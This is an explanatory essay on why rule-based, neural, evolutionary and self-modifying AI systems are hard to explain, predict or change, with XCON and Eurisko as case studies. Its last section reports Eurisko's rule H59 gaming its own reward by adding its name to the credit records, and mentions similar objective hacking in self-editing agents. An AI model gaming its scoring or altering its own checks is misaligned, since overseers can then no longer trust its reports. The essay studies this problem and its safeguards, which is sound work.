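# Why AI systems that rewrite themselves or combine several techniques are hard to understand

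## The four techniques and what it means to understand a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers several techniques that have little in common. Some programs reason with rules that people wrote by hand. Some are neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training. Others are produced by a search modelled on natural selection, and a few rewrite their own instructions. A *combined system* joins two or more of these techniques so that they pass results to one another or alter one another. A system is *opaque* when people cannot explain, predict or safely change its behaviour, even if they can read all its parts. Engineers have built combined systems since the 1980s, and some have admitted that they could not explain their own system's behaviour. Each technique also brings difficulties of its own, apart from those caused by combining them, so it helps to look at them separately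 first.

### Rules, networks, evolution and self-modification

An *expert system* is a program that reasons with many if-then rules, which its builders collect from human experts. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules was roughly this: if the bacterium is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides*. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask how the program had reached it and see the rules it had used.

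A *neural network* has no such rules to list. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts. The network consists of layers of small units, and every unit does the same dull piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that training also adjusts. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered such a network in a contest to classify photographs, and it did far better than every other approach, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reported in 2016.

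*Evolutionary search* scores candidates with a test called the *evaluator*, keeps the best, varies or recombines them, and repeats. According to Discover, John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan created the first genetic algorithms, an early form of the method, in the 1960s. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called *genetic programming*. Its best-known champion is John Koza of Stanford. Popular Science's *John Koza has built invention machine* (2006) describes how his software designed a telescope eyepiece to get around an existing patent. The software altered some lenses at random, copied others unchanged, and threw out most of the weak ones. After 295 generations, it produced a design that outperformed the patented one.

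A *self-modifying program* changes its own instructions, rules or code. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the mild example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains stop.

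Two newer terms build on these. A *language model* is a neural network trained on text that can write prose and code. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. Asked to fix a bug, an agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, without human intervention. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. This code, together with its prompts and tools, is also called the *scaffold*. So an agent is a combined system from the start, made of trained weights and hand-written code. Because a language model can write code, an agent can also edit its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 does.

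### Reading the parts

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a Humvee to drive. A camera filmed the road, and a neural network learned to match the images to Pomerleau's steering. On each trip he trained the network for a few minutes and then let it drive. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel.

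Pomerleau had programmed this network and could have printed out every weight, but the printout would have told him very little, since no single weight stood for "road" or "bridge". Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compares this to a phone number in someone's memory. The first digit is presumably stored across many synapses, but nobody could point to it. Pomerleau learned more by testing the network on many different images and comparing its responses. He found that it had been using grassy roadsides as a guide to the direction of the road, and that the look of the bridge had disrupted its responses. Scientific American describes this as opening the black box, which slightly overstates what he did. He inferred what the network depended on from its responses, much as one might with an animal, and the weights remained as unreadable as before.

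Having access to the parts, then, is different from understanding the system. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could compute by hand exactly how the network would steer for a given picture and still not know about the grass.

"Understanding" is a vague word, and it is easier to handle as three separate tests. Can people *explain* what the system did, in terms that also cover what it would have done if the scene had been slightly different? Can they *predict* what it will do in new conditions? Can they *change* one thing it does without breaking the rest?

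Pomerleau's network can only partly be understood. Its reliance on grass explains the swerve and suggests that it will have trouble in tunnels and car parks, but not which way it will turn the wheel there. Changing its behaviour is harder still. Although an engineer can delete a bad rule from an expert system (perhaps not safely), the network's weights contain no rule about grass to delete. The engineer can retrain the network on pictures of bridges, but retraining shifts many weights at once, including those that worked well on ordinary roads.

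A system's success on a task also doesn't show that people understand it. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, imagines a network trained on old mammograms from women who later did or did not develop breast cancer. The network might detect a marker that no doctor knows about, and its forecasts might be very accurate. A woman deciding whether to have a preventive mastectomy would then have a reliable estimate of her risk but no explanation for it.

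### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised this worry in 1976, in a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* titled "Incomprehensible Programs". He was writing about large, ordinary programs rather than neural networks. Teams had patched these programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on. Although every line was available to read, nobody had a theory of the whole program. Such systems started out as aids to human judgement, but in time they became indispensable even though their users no longer understood them. The essay *The Limits of Computation* finds the same pattern in today's networked software.

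Reviewers were divided. In a review sent to the New York Times, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who had helped build an early expert system, called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". In another review, reposted by akito-fujita (2023), the reviewer concedes that programs are hard to understand but argues that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. MYCIN did roughly this. Such a remedy helps, but it addresses only the test of explanation. Even when a program can explain all its reasoning about one patient, its owners may still be unable to predict how a new rule would affect its reasoning about the next.

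Rosenberg (1980), one of Weizenbaum's students, took the idea further in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT. Rosenberg complained that many systems were so complex that it was almost impossible to explain, predict or trace their operation, and that they were hard to modify even in minor ways. This comes close to the three tests. Rosenberg also argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and what they need to know. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it. So the claim that "nobody understands" a system is incomplete unless we know what those people were trying to do with it.

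Rosenberg's thesis also considers responsibility. It quotes a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" when people defer to the machine's output. Rosenberg added that some systems have evolved into their present form, and that it is hard to name anyone as their author. She meant this figuratively, about software that people kept patching, but it is close to a literal description of Koza's eyepiece.

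### Barrat's black boxes

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, brought the worry to a general audience in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book about the danger of superintelligent machines. In an excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat calls both genetic algorithms and neural networks "black box" systems, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but nobody understands what happens in between. He concludes that their output "can't ever be predicted", and that they can therefore never be "truly and verifiably 'safe.'"

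The book also briefly discusses combining techniques, in another excerpt, The Daily Beast's *This is what happens when you teach machines*. Barrat expects the builders of human-level AI to use "cognitive architectures", designs that join many components into one mind-like whole. If some of these components are black boxes, as he thinks they almost certainly will be, the system will have "layers of unknowability" at its heart. Alongside this, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro remarks that you may understand the first version of a program that rewrites itself, but it may then change into something you no longer understand.

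Barrat assumes, without arguing for it, that each technique adds a layer of opacity, but this need not be so. Evolutionary search does not always produce something inscrutable. It did in Barrat's own example, where Koza's method produced an electrical circuit that worked more accurately than the human design for the same job but had seemingly superfluous parts that nobody could explain. (Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit of the 1990s is a better-documented case of the same kind.) But Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt used a similar search in Eureqa, a 2009 program that starts with random combinations of plus signs, minus signs, sines and cosines and modifies them until they fit the data. From data on swinging pendulums, it rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics, in formulas that a physicist can read. Lipson told Scientific American that a Eureqa model usually has about a dozen parameters, while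 a neural network has millions. Whether people can understand the result seems to depend more on what evolutionary search is used to produce, and the language it is expressed in, than on the use of evolutionary search itself.

A better argument for Barrat's conclusion than the one he gives is that when one technique feeds another, one part can exploit a harmless quirk in the other. In 2014 a group around Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, found that image-recognising networks could classify a pattern of black and yellow stripes as a school bus. The group had bred many of its pictures by evolutionary search, using the network to score them. An ordinary user might never have run into the quirk, but the search found it because it favoured pictures that scored highly. So someone can know how the network and the search each work in general and still be surprised by what they do together.

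### From "nobody understands" to "can't ever be predicted"

The first step of Barrat's argument is unclear because he counts the network's weights and activations among its transparent inputs. They actually lie between the input and the output, and anyone who has the network can read them. So by "nobody understands" he has to mean that people can see the workings but can't make sense of them. This fairly describes Pomerleau's position on the day of the swerve. But does it follow that nobody can predict the output?

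People can predict a system's behavior without understanding how it works. With fixed weights and no randomness, a network always gives the same output for the same input, so one can predict it perfectly by running a copy. But that doesn't help with inputs nobody has yet, such as a photo of a bridge that hasn't been taken. People can also know a regularity without knowing what causes it. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from old records with no idea of the mechanism. Similarly, Clune's team found that patterns that fooled one network, such as stripes it classified as a bus, drew the same responses from networks trained on different data sets. Someone who can't explain why one network mistakes stripes for a bus therefore still has a decent chance of correctly predicting that another network will do the same.

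People can also understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum, points out that you may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Its programmers understood its method thoroughly, but they could not have named the move in advance without running the program or doing its millions of calculations some other way.

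Barrat does not hold to his claim that these systems "can't ever be predicted". In the opening chapter, he reports that theorists think it possible to determine an advanced AI's basic drives, such as a drive to avoid being switched off, but warns that scientists will probably not manage to determine its behaviour precisely. A passage readers collected in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* goes further and states that people can know "with some precision" how advanced AI systems will behave. The charitable reading is that people can predict broad tendencies but not single acts, which is a respectable position but much weaker than his original claim. He also grants that scientists do not routinely lose control of black-box systems.

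Baldi thinks the concern about understanding AI systems is overdone, because people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. He is right that people don't always need an explanation before they trust something. But they have had a very long time to learn how human beings go wrong, and they design roads, licences and insurance with those errors in mind. They know that drivers get tired and drunk. An image classifier can fail in ways that drivers usually don't, such as mistaking a pattern of stripes for a bus.

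Barrat overstates his argument, but the part about *verifiable* safety still holds. Testing covers only the cases that somebody thought to test, and Pomerleau's tests before the bridge had all gone well.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing cannot guarantee that software is safe, and no checking program can correctly label every piece of software "safe" or "unsafe". This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which states that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is a property of behaviour if it depends on what the program computes and not on how its text looks, so "has fewer than a hundred lines" does not count.

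*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof in an appendix. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose there were a checker for the property "turns the wheel hard left for at least one picture". For any program X and input w, we could write a small steering program that ignores the picture, runs X on w, and turns hard left if X finishes. If X runs forever, the steering program never turns the wheel. It therefore has the property exactly when X finishes, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property.

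This result often comes up in arguments about AI. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends using it in a classroom exercise, in which students look for products whose advertised claims would require deciding such a property for arbitrary programs. The exercise is a good one, but the word "arbitrary" is essential, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People may still be able to establish the property for a particular program. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that no general procedure sorts programs into safe and unsafe, but a particular program may well have a safety proof that covers infinitely many inputs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for the core of an operating system, and Xavier Leroy published one for a compiler.

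Because of the theorem, no checking tool can do everything that *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists as desirable: settle every property of every program, need no human help, and always finish. But one can give up some of these goals. People can supply part of the proof. The tool can reject some programs that are fine, as the type checkers in everyday programming languages do. Or programmers can restrict the language. In Rocq, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, the rules on recursion guarantee that every program finishes, so Turing's problem does not arise.

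Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a network like Pomerleau's, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, and a digital camera can deliver only finitely many pictures. In principle, one could check them all. But a picture of 30 by 30 pixels with 16 shades of grey already allows 16⁹⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with more than a thousand digits. Somebody would also have to write down what safe steering is for each picture, and a proof that the program meets that specification would not show that the specification was right. Rosenberg made a similar complaint in 1980, that program verification deals with the program, while much of the incomprehensibility comes from the larger system of people and purposes around it.

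### Disguise and real change

A proof also applies only to a particular piece of code. This matters a great deal for programs that rewrite themselves, because a proof about the original code doesn't cover the rewritten version.

Not every rewrite is a change in this sense, however. Yampolskiy reserves the term "self-modification" for code that alters its appearance but keeps the same underlying algorithm. Some computer viruses re-encode their instructions each time they copy themselves so that scanning software will not recognise them, and some companies scramble their products in the same way to keep competitors from copying them. He distinguishes this from code that improves itself. In the most extreme form, which he calls recursive self-improvement, a program repeatedly replaces its own method with a fundamentally different one. In 2015 he described this as purely theoretical. Most of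 what people had built fell between the two, such as genetic algorithms that tune a program's parameters without changing its basic method.

Disguise makes a program harder to explain but no harder to predict. A virus re-encodes itself to make its code hard to read, but whatever an analyst has learned by watching it at work remains true afterward. Real self-modification can do the opposite. The new code may be tidy, commented and quite easy to read, but the old test results are little use for predicting its behavior because they describe the previous version.

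The two are not always easy to tell apart. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing, so there is no general method for checking whether a program that has rewritten itself differs in any important way. Particular cases are often manageable. Yampolskiy suspects that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than proving the safety of something completely new, which seems plausible as long as the modifications stay slight. He also asks whether some parts, such as the encoded goals and the verifier, would have to stay fixed from one version to the next. Passing a check is weak evidence if the program can rewrite its own verifier.

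## XCON, an expert system whose readable rules became hard to maintain

A program can become opaque without any learning, evolution or self-modification. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to check and complete its customers' orders. People had written all its rules, and a programmer could read any of them. After seven years it had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON still did its job satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

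### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let customers choose their parts individually, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part went, which was fiddly. For example, one kind of box had room for five small backplanes, the racks that circuit boards plug into. A large backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those two drew their power from different regulators. The VAX-11/780, the first model the program handled, had about 420 possible components, and much of the knowledge about combining them existed only in the heads of Digital's experts.

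Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to build a prototype expert system. He called it R1, and the version Digital used in production became known as XCON. The table gives the system's size at various dates. The counts up to 1980 come from McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) and the last one from Soloway and colleagues.

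| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | After five months of corrections by experts |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | After additions such as floor plans and customers' special requirements |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of growth |

The program grew mainly by gaining rules for exceptions. Digital's experts could easily describe the ordinary way to do each subtask, but they rarely thought of the exceptions until they saw the program get one wrong. McDermott (1980) recalls in *R1* that they would "look at me strangely" and ask how it could have done that. He would then find the rule responsible, copy it and add a condition to the copy to handle the special case. He estimated that the special situations needed twice as much knowledge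 as the basic task.

At the time, McDermott considered this a strength of the method. He wrote that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy", and his early results supported him. In a trial in late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all of which he fixed easily. But in regular factory use between May and December 1980, the people supervising the program filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports had five kinds of cause, each about equally common. In one kind, the program had been right and the person reporting the problem was confused.

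According to Soloway and colleagues, by 1987 about half of XCON's rules, some 3,100, changed every year. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate by Digital, that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year, and calls this maintenance the most serious drawback of the production rules. The rules changed partly because each new product could require new or altered ones. People made these changes by hand, whereas Eurisko, an expert system of the same period, could rewrite its own rules.

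### Match, choose and act

An ordinary program carries out its instructions in the order in which the programmer wrote them, apart from jumps and loops that the programmer also wrote. XCON's rules had no such order. The program kept a list of facts about the current order, called *working memory*, and repeated three steps:

1. **Match.** It compares the rules with working memory and finds every rule whose conditions hold.
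2. **Choose.** If several rules match, it picks one by a fixed strategy.
3. **Act.** It carries out the chosen rule's actions, which add, change or delete facts. Programmers say that the rule has *fired*.

The program then matches its rules against the facts again, because the new facts may satisfy different rules. It stops when no rule matches or when a rule halts it. In 20 sample orders that McDermott analysed, the program needed an average of 1,056 cycles per order, and on almost every cycle it had several rules to choose from.

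The choice of rule often made no difference to the result. When it did, R1 relied heavily on the *special case strategy*. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches and at least one more, the program fires the more specific rule. For example, one of R1's rules put an available power supply into the cabinet for any module of a certain class. Another applied only if the module was a "unibus adaptor", and it installed a particular regulator along with the power supply. For an adaptor with both parts available, both rules matched, and the second fired because it was more specific, even though neither rule mentioned the other.

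The program also used this strategy to leave a subtask. McDermott had grouped the rules into subtasks, which he called *contexts*. Each context had a rule for closing it, whose only condition was that the context was active. The rule did not check whether the work was finished. Because it was the most general rule in its group, it fired only when none of the others matched. Someone who read only this rule would think that the program left each subtask as soon as it had started it.

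McDermott understood these effects and used them deliberately. But the order of execution depended on how each rule compared with all the others that matched, so a programmer could not read it from any single rule. Adding a rule could change the order, even if the programmer didn't edit the existing ones.

### A fourth rule that breaks three others

A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that working memory contains four facts: a module is waiting, a slot is free, a regulator is available, and the order includes a backup battery. The program has three rules:

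- **Rule 1:** If a module is waiting and a slot is free, put the module in the slot.
- **Rule 2:** If a module is in a slot and a regulator is available, use the regulator to power the module.
- **Rule 3:** If a module has power, draw it on the assembly diagram.

At first only rule 1 matches. When it fires, rule 2 can fire, and then rule 3. By the end, the module is in its slot, has power, and appears on the diagram.

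Later, someone notices that the program has been forgetting to give batteries a regulator and adds another rule:

- **Rule 4:** If a module is waiting, a slot is free, a regulator is available and the order includes a battery, put the module in the slot and give the regulator to the battery.

Now rules 1 and 4 both match at the start. Rule 4 fires first because it uses both of rule 1's facts and two more. It puts the module in the slot, as rule 1 would have done, but also removes the fact that a regulator is available. Rule 2 needs that fact, so it can no longer fire. Without power for the module, rule 3 cannot fire either, and the technician receives a diagram with a module missing.

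Each of the four rules looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only in some orders. If there is no battery, rule 4 never matches, and if there are two regulators, rule 2 uses the second. A programmer could test the new rule on several orders and see nothing wrong. The complaint, when it comes, is about the diagram, so rule 3 is the obvious place to look even though it is correct.

The same mechanism is useful when people intend it. McDermott describes how, in R1's normal operation, a rule that applies will fire unless a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation so that the more general rule no longer applies. An exception and a bug can therefore work in the same way, differing only in whether somebody wanted the result.

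### Counting the pairs

A careful programmer might want to check every pair of rules for such conflicts. With n rules, each can be paired with n − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

XCON's 750 rules in 1979 formed 280,875 pairs, and its 6,200 rules in 1987 formed about 19.2 million. The number of rules had risen about eightfold, and the number of pairs almost seventyfold. A system with 10,000 rules would have about 50 million pairs. Counting pairs also leaves out faults that occur only when three rules combine.

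These numbers somewhat overstate the problem, because most pairs of rules never competed. A rule could fire only while its own context was active, so a rule about cables could not compete with one about power supplies. In 1980 R1 had 84 contexts (apart from those that produced its output), with about eight rules each. Eight rules make 28 pairs, so only about 2,350 pairs shared a context, roughly 1% of all the pairs among those rules. McDermott reported that harmful side effects were rare at this stage and usually stayed within the context of the changed rule.

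Contexts limited only which rules could compete for the next step. Facts stayed in working memory after a context closed, so a rule could delete a fact that a rule in a different context needed hundreds of cycles later. A programmer could have a computer list all the rules that delete a kind of fact used elsewhere. But many rules dealt with the same kinds of fact, such as modules and free slots, so the list would have been long and most of its entries harmless. Someone who knew the hardware would have had to decide which entries mattered.

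McDermott met this difficulty when he tried to measure how strongly the rules were connected. For each rule, he wanted to know how many others could fire immediately before or after it. He called an exact count "more or less impossible", because he would have to trace the effects of every possible customer order. He could only give limits. The contexts implied that, on average, no more than about eight rules could follow a given rule. In his 20 sample orders the average was about two, but one rule had 12 different successors. He suspected the true average was considerably higher than two, since nearly a third of the rules had not fired in any of the sample orders.

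XCON did well on some tests of understanding and badly on another. After a run, people could list the rules that had fired and reconstruct how the program reached its answer. They could also predict its answer to a particular order by running it, and the answers were usually right. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that it was 95–98% accurate and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. But programmers could not tell from its record on past orders what would happen when they added a rule to the existing 6,200.

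### What the rules left out

When maintainers changed a rule, they also had trouble telling why it had been written. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, summarises an analysis of XCON's code, which found that programmers had used "diverse tricks" over the years to make rules fire in the right order. Some rules served more than one situation. A condition might state a fact about computers or only hold the rule back until another had fired, and the two look the same in the rule's text.

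William Clancey had found similar gaps in MYCIN, the medical program described earlier, when he tried to use its rules to teach students. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and checking each rule's conditions in the order they appeared. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* explains that MYCIN's builders therefore put the most important conditions first, so that the program would ask the doctor about them first. The order reflected a strategy for conducting a consultation, but the rules didn't state that strategy. Although "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A", swapping two conditions in a MYCIN rule could change the questions the program asked.

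Clancey also pointed out in a 1983 paper that the rules omitted the medical reasons behind them. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but left out the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. The omission matters mainly when someone has to decide whether to make an exception, perhaps for a child with a dangerous infection that no other drug will treat.

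This weakens the case for the remedy that Weizenbaum's reviewer proposed, a program that shows its reasoning, because MYCIN could not give a doctor a reason that its builders had not included. Some researchers try to extract rules from neural networks, but this may leave the same problem, since an accurate list of rules can still omit what people need to know to change it.

### Rewriting XCON

There were early signs of Digital's difficulties. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language. They cut about 150 rules by removing repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was likely to leave a rule base "convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to understand. He thought the program would probably need more than one such rewrite.

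He was right. In the mid-1980s Digital developed a new rule language and programming method called RIME and began to write XCON's successor in it. According to Neumann, it gave the rules more structure in three ways. Programmers assigned rules with a common purpose to a "problem space", which corresponded to a subtask. They could then give that problem space an explicit method, such as this one in four steps:

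1. Propose some possible actions.
2. Eliminate the unsuitable ones.
3. Apply one that remains.
4. Evaluate the result, and either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

To choose a power supply, for instance, the program might propose all the available ones, eliminate those with the wrong voltage, install one of the rest, and check whether any module still lacked power. Finally, RIME provided templates for the permitted kinds of rule, so programmers could no longer invent their own tricks for controlling the order in which rules ran.

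This method records the sequence of the main steps where a maintainer can find it. The templates might also have caught rule 4 in the example above, which both places a module and allocates a regulator. But they would not necessarily have revealed that the battery and the module both needed the last regulator, because that conflict depends on the contents of the customer's order, and even a tidier rule can use a part that another rule needs.

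The evidence on how much RIME helped is thin. While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, so their paper doesn't cover how that version held up over years of changes. Neumann calls RIME a "partial remedy" and blames the original choice of language for the trouble. He argues that rules suit problems in which the order of the steps hardly matters, but XCON's task had a definite order that its programmers had to impose through the rules. He contrasts XCON with SICONFEX, a program that Siemens built in 1985 to configure operating systems. Its code was equivalent in size to several thousand rules, but rules played only a minor part in it.

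Neumann's diagnosis accounts well for the tricks and the rules whose purposes had been forgotten, but not for all of the difficulty. Half of XCON changed every year because Digital's products changed, and its maintainers would have had to keep up with those changes in any programming language. SICONFEX was only about three years old when Neumann wrote, too young to be evidence of how a program with fewer rules would fare after seven years of growth.

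## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

While people at Digital edited XCON's rules by hand, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was building Eurisko, a program that could edit its own rules. He worked on it from 1976 into the 1980s, mostly at Stanford University. Eurisko started with rules that people had written, but it could change them or add new ones, and it kept or dropped rules according to their results.

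Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with some elementary set theory and 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. It got as far as arithmetic and then produced less and less of value. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that he first attributed this to a shortage of heuristics suited to the new fields AM had reached. The obvious solution was a program that could discover heuristics as well as concepts.

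### Rules divided into slots

For years this did not work. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each a lump of code in the programming language Lisp, and some ran to more than a page. When one heuristic altered another's code, the result was nearly always useless or worse. Lenat gradually broke the lumps into smaller pieces with fixed purposes, until the average piece was 3 lines long instead of 60.

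He kept the pieces of each heuristic together in a record called a *unit*, which had a named *slot* for each piece. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the journalist George Johnson compares a unit to a box whose slots hold information about it. A heuristic's slots included these:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick test of whether the rule might apply |
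| IfTrulyRelevant | A slower, fuller test |
| ThenConjecture | Code that proposes a conjecture |
| ThenConjectureFailedRecord | How often that code has ended in an error |
| Worth | A score for how useful the rule has been |

Numbers, weapons and ships were units too, so a heuristic could edit another heuristic the same way it edited a ship. Even the slot names were units, and the program sometimes created new ones.

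Worth scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and were one influence on what the program did next. Eurisko first picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and then a task from that topic's list. Each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. Before starting the top task, the program checked whether those reasons still held. If the task's rating fell below that of the second task, the program put it back on the list. It then collected the heuristics that might help. Other things being equal, it preferred specific rules to general ones (as XCON did), quick rules to slow ones, and high-Worth rules to low-Worth ones. A rule that seldom produced anything useful lost Worth and so tended to run later, if at all.

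Lenat had also stored this selection procedure as units so that Eurisko could improve it. Every significant change the program made to it introduced a bug.

### One edit from start to finish

Lenat traces what happened to a heuristic called H12. It had run many times with good results, which triggered another heuristic: if something has often succeeded, try to make it more general. That rule added a task to a list rather than editing H12 directly, and the task reached the top some time later.

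Several heuristics then proposed ways to generalise H12. One found that the quick test in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot joined its conditions with AND, and created a copy, H12′, that used OR instead. To take an invented example, if the original test required a concept to be a function *and* to have at least ten known examples, the new test would accept any concept that met either condition.

H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 had. But the fuller test rejected the extra cases, so the new rule never did any more useful work, and its quick test was no faster. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

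- Never replace AND with OR in an "if" slot.
- Never generalise an IfPotentiallyRelevant slot.
- Never change the main connective in any slot.

A single failure was weak evidence for such sweeping rules, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

This edit is easy to follow because each step was small and the program recorded what it did. Predicting it would have been much harder, because it depended on H12's past successes, the other tasks waiting on the list and the heuristics that existed when its turn came. Afterwards Eurisko also had two new rules about editing rules, so the same situation might not have led to the same edit again.

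### The Traveller fleets

Lenat's best-known test of Eurisko was a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which allowed around 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. A fleet could contain up to a hundred ships. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 units that he added by hand.

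The program altered a fleet, simulated a battle and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winning design, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule fitted those battles, it designed new fleets that followed one rule but not the others, and tested them in simulated battles. Its alterations were random at first, but later it used the rules it had learned to guide them.

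Lenat had started Eurisko with a fleet of about 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had settled on a similar fleet after their own computer analysis, and most players used one too. By July 1981, when Lenat entered the national tournament in California, Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle, the enemy's big guns sank 15 of these ships in the first exchange, while Eurisko's fleet sank 5 of the enemy's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

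Lenat won the tournament, although he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules to ban his fleet's oddities, and in 1982 he won again with very fast ships with no armour.

Some of the fleet's strength came from quirks in the rulebook. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 on board, enough to fight on as before. Lenat admitted that the program had mostly found loopholes and that a real navy could learn little from it, but he didn't mind because the aim was to win.

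The rules that Eurisko wrote for itself were readable, but they could give the wrong reason for a success or failure. Energy guns did badly in the simulations, and the program derived a rule that a weapon that can't hit anything at one range, such as long range, is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice. However, the guns had failed mainly because a designer could buy a ship enough armour to make them harmless. Someone who read the rule to find out why the fleet had so few energy guns would have got a plausible but largely mistaken answer.

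Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding "those he understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. These figures can only be an impression, since he does not report a run without his editing. His editing also makes it hard to judge how readable Eurisko's rules were by nature, because the rules he understood were more likely to survive.

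### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and examined it, but they could not see what it was doing so well. They found out only by monitoring it as it ran. Whenever the program made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The problem came from combining two features of the system. Rewarding rules for good discoveries was reasonable, and the whole project depended on letting rules edit records. But a rule could also edit the records that decided its reward, so it could earn a high score without discovering anything. This is now called *objective hacking*, and it has also occurred in agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

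Deleting H59 would still have left other rules able to cheat in the same way. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the program could not change. This was an early, practical answer to Yampolskiy's later question about which parts of a self-modifying program should stay fixed.

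Protecting the code was probably the right answer, but only a partial one. It can stop a rule from tampering with the score but can't ensure that the score measures what people care about. The ships with 101 crew beat the evaluator by exploiting the way it counted, without breaking any rule or altering any record.

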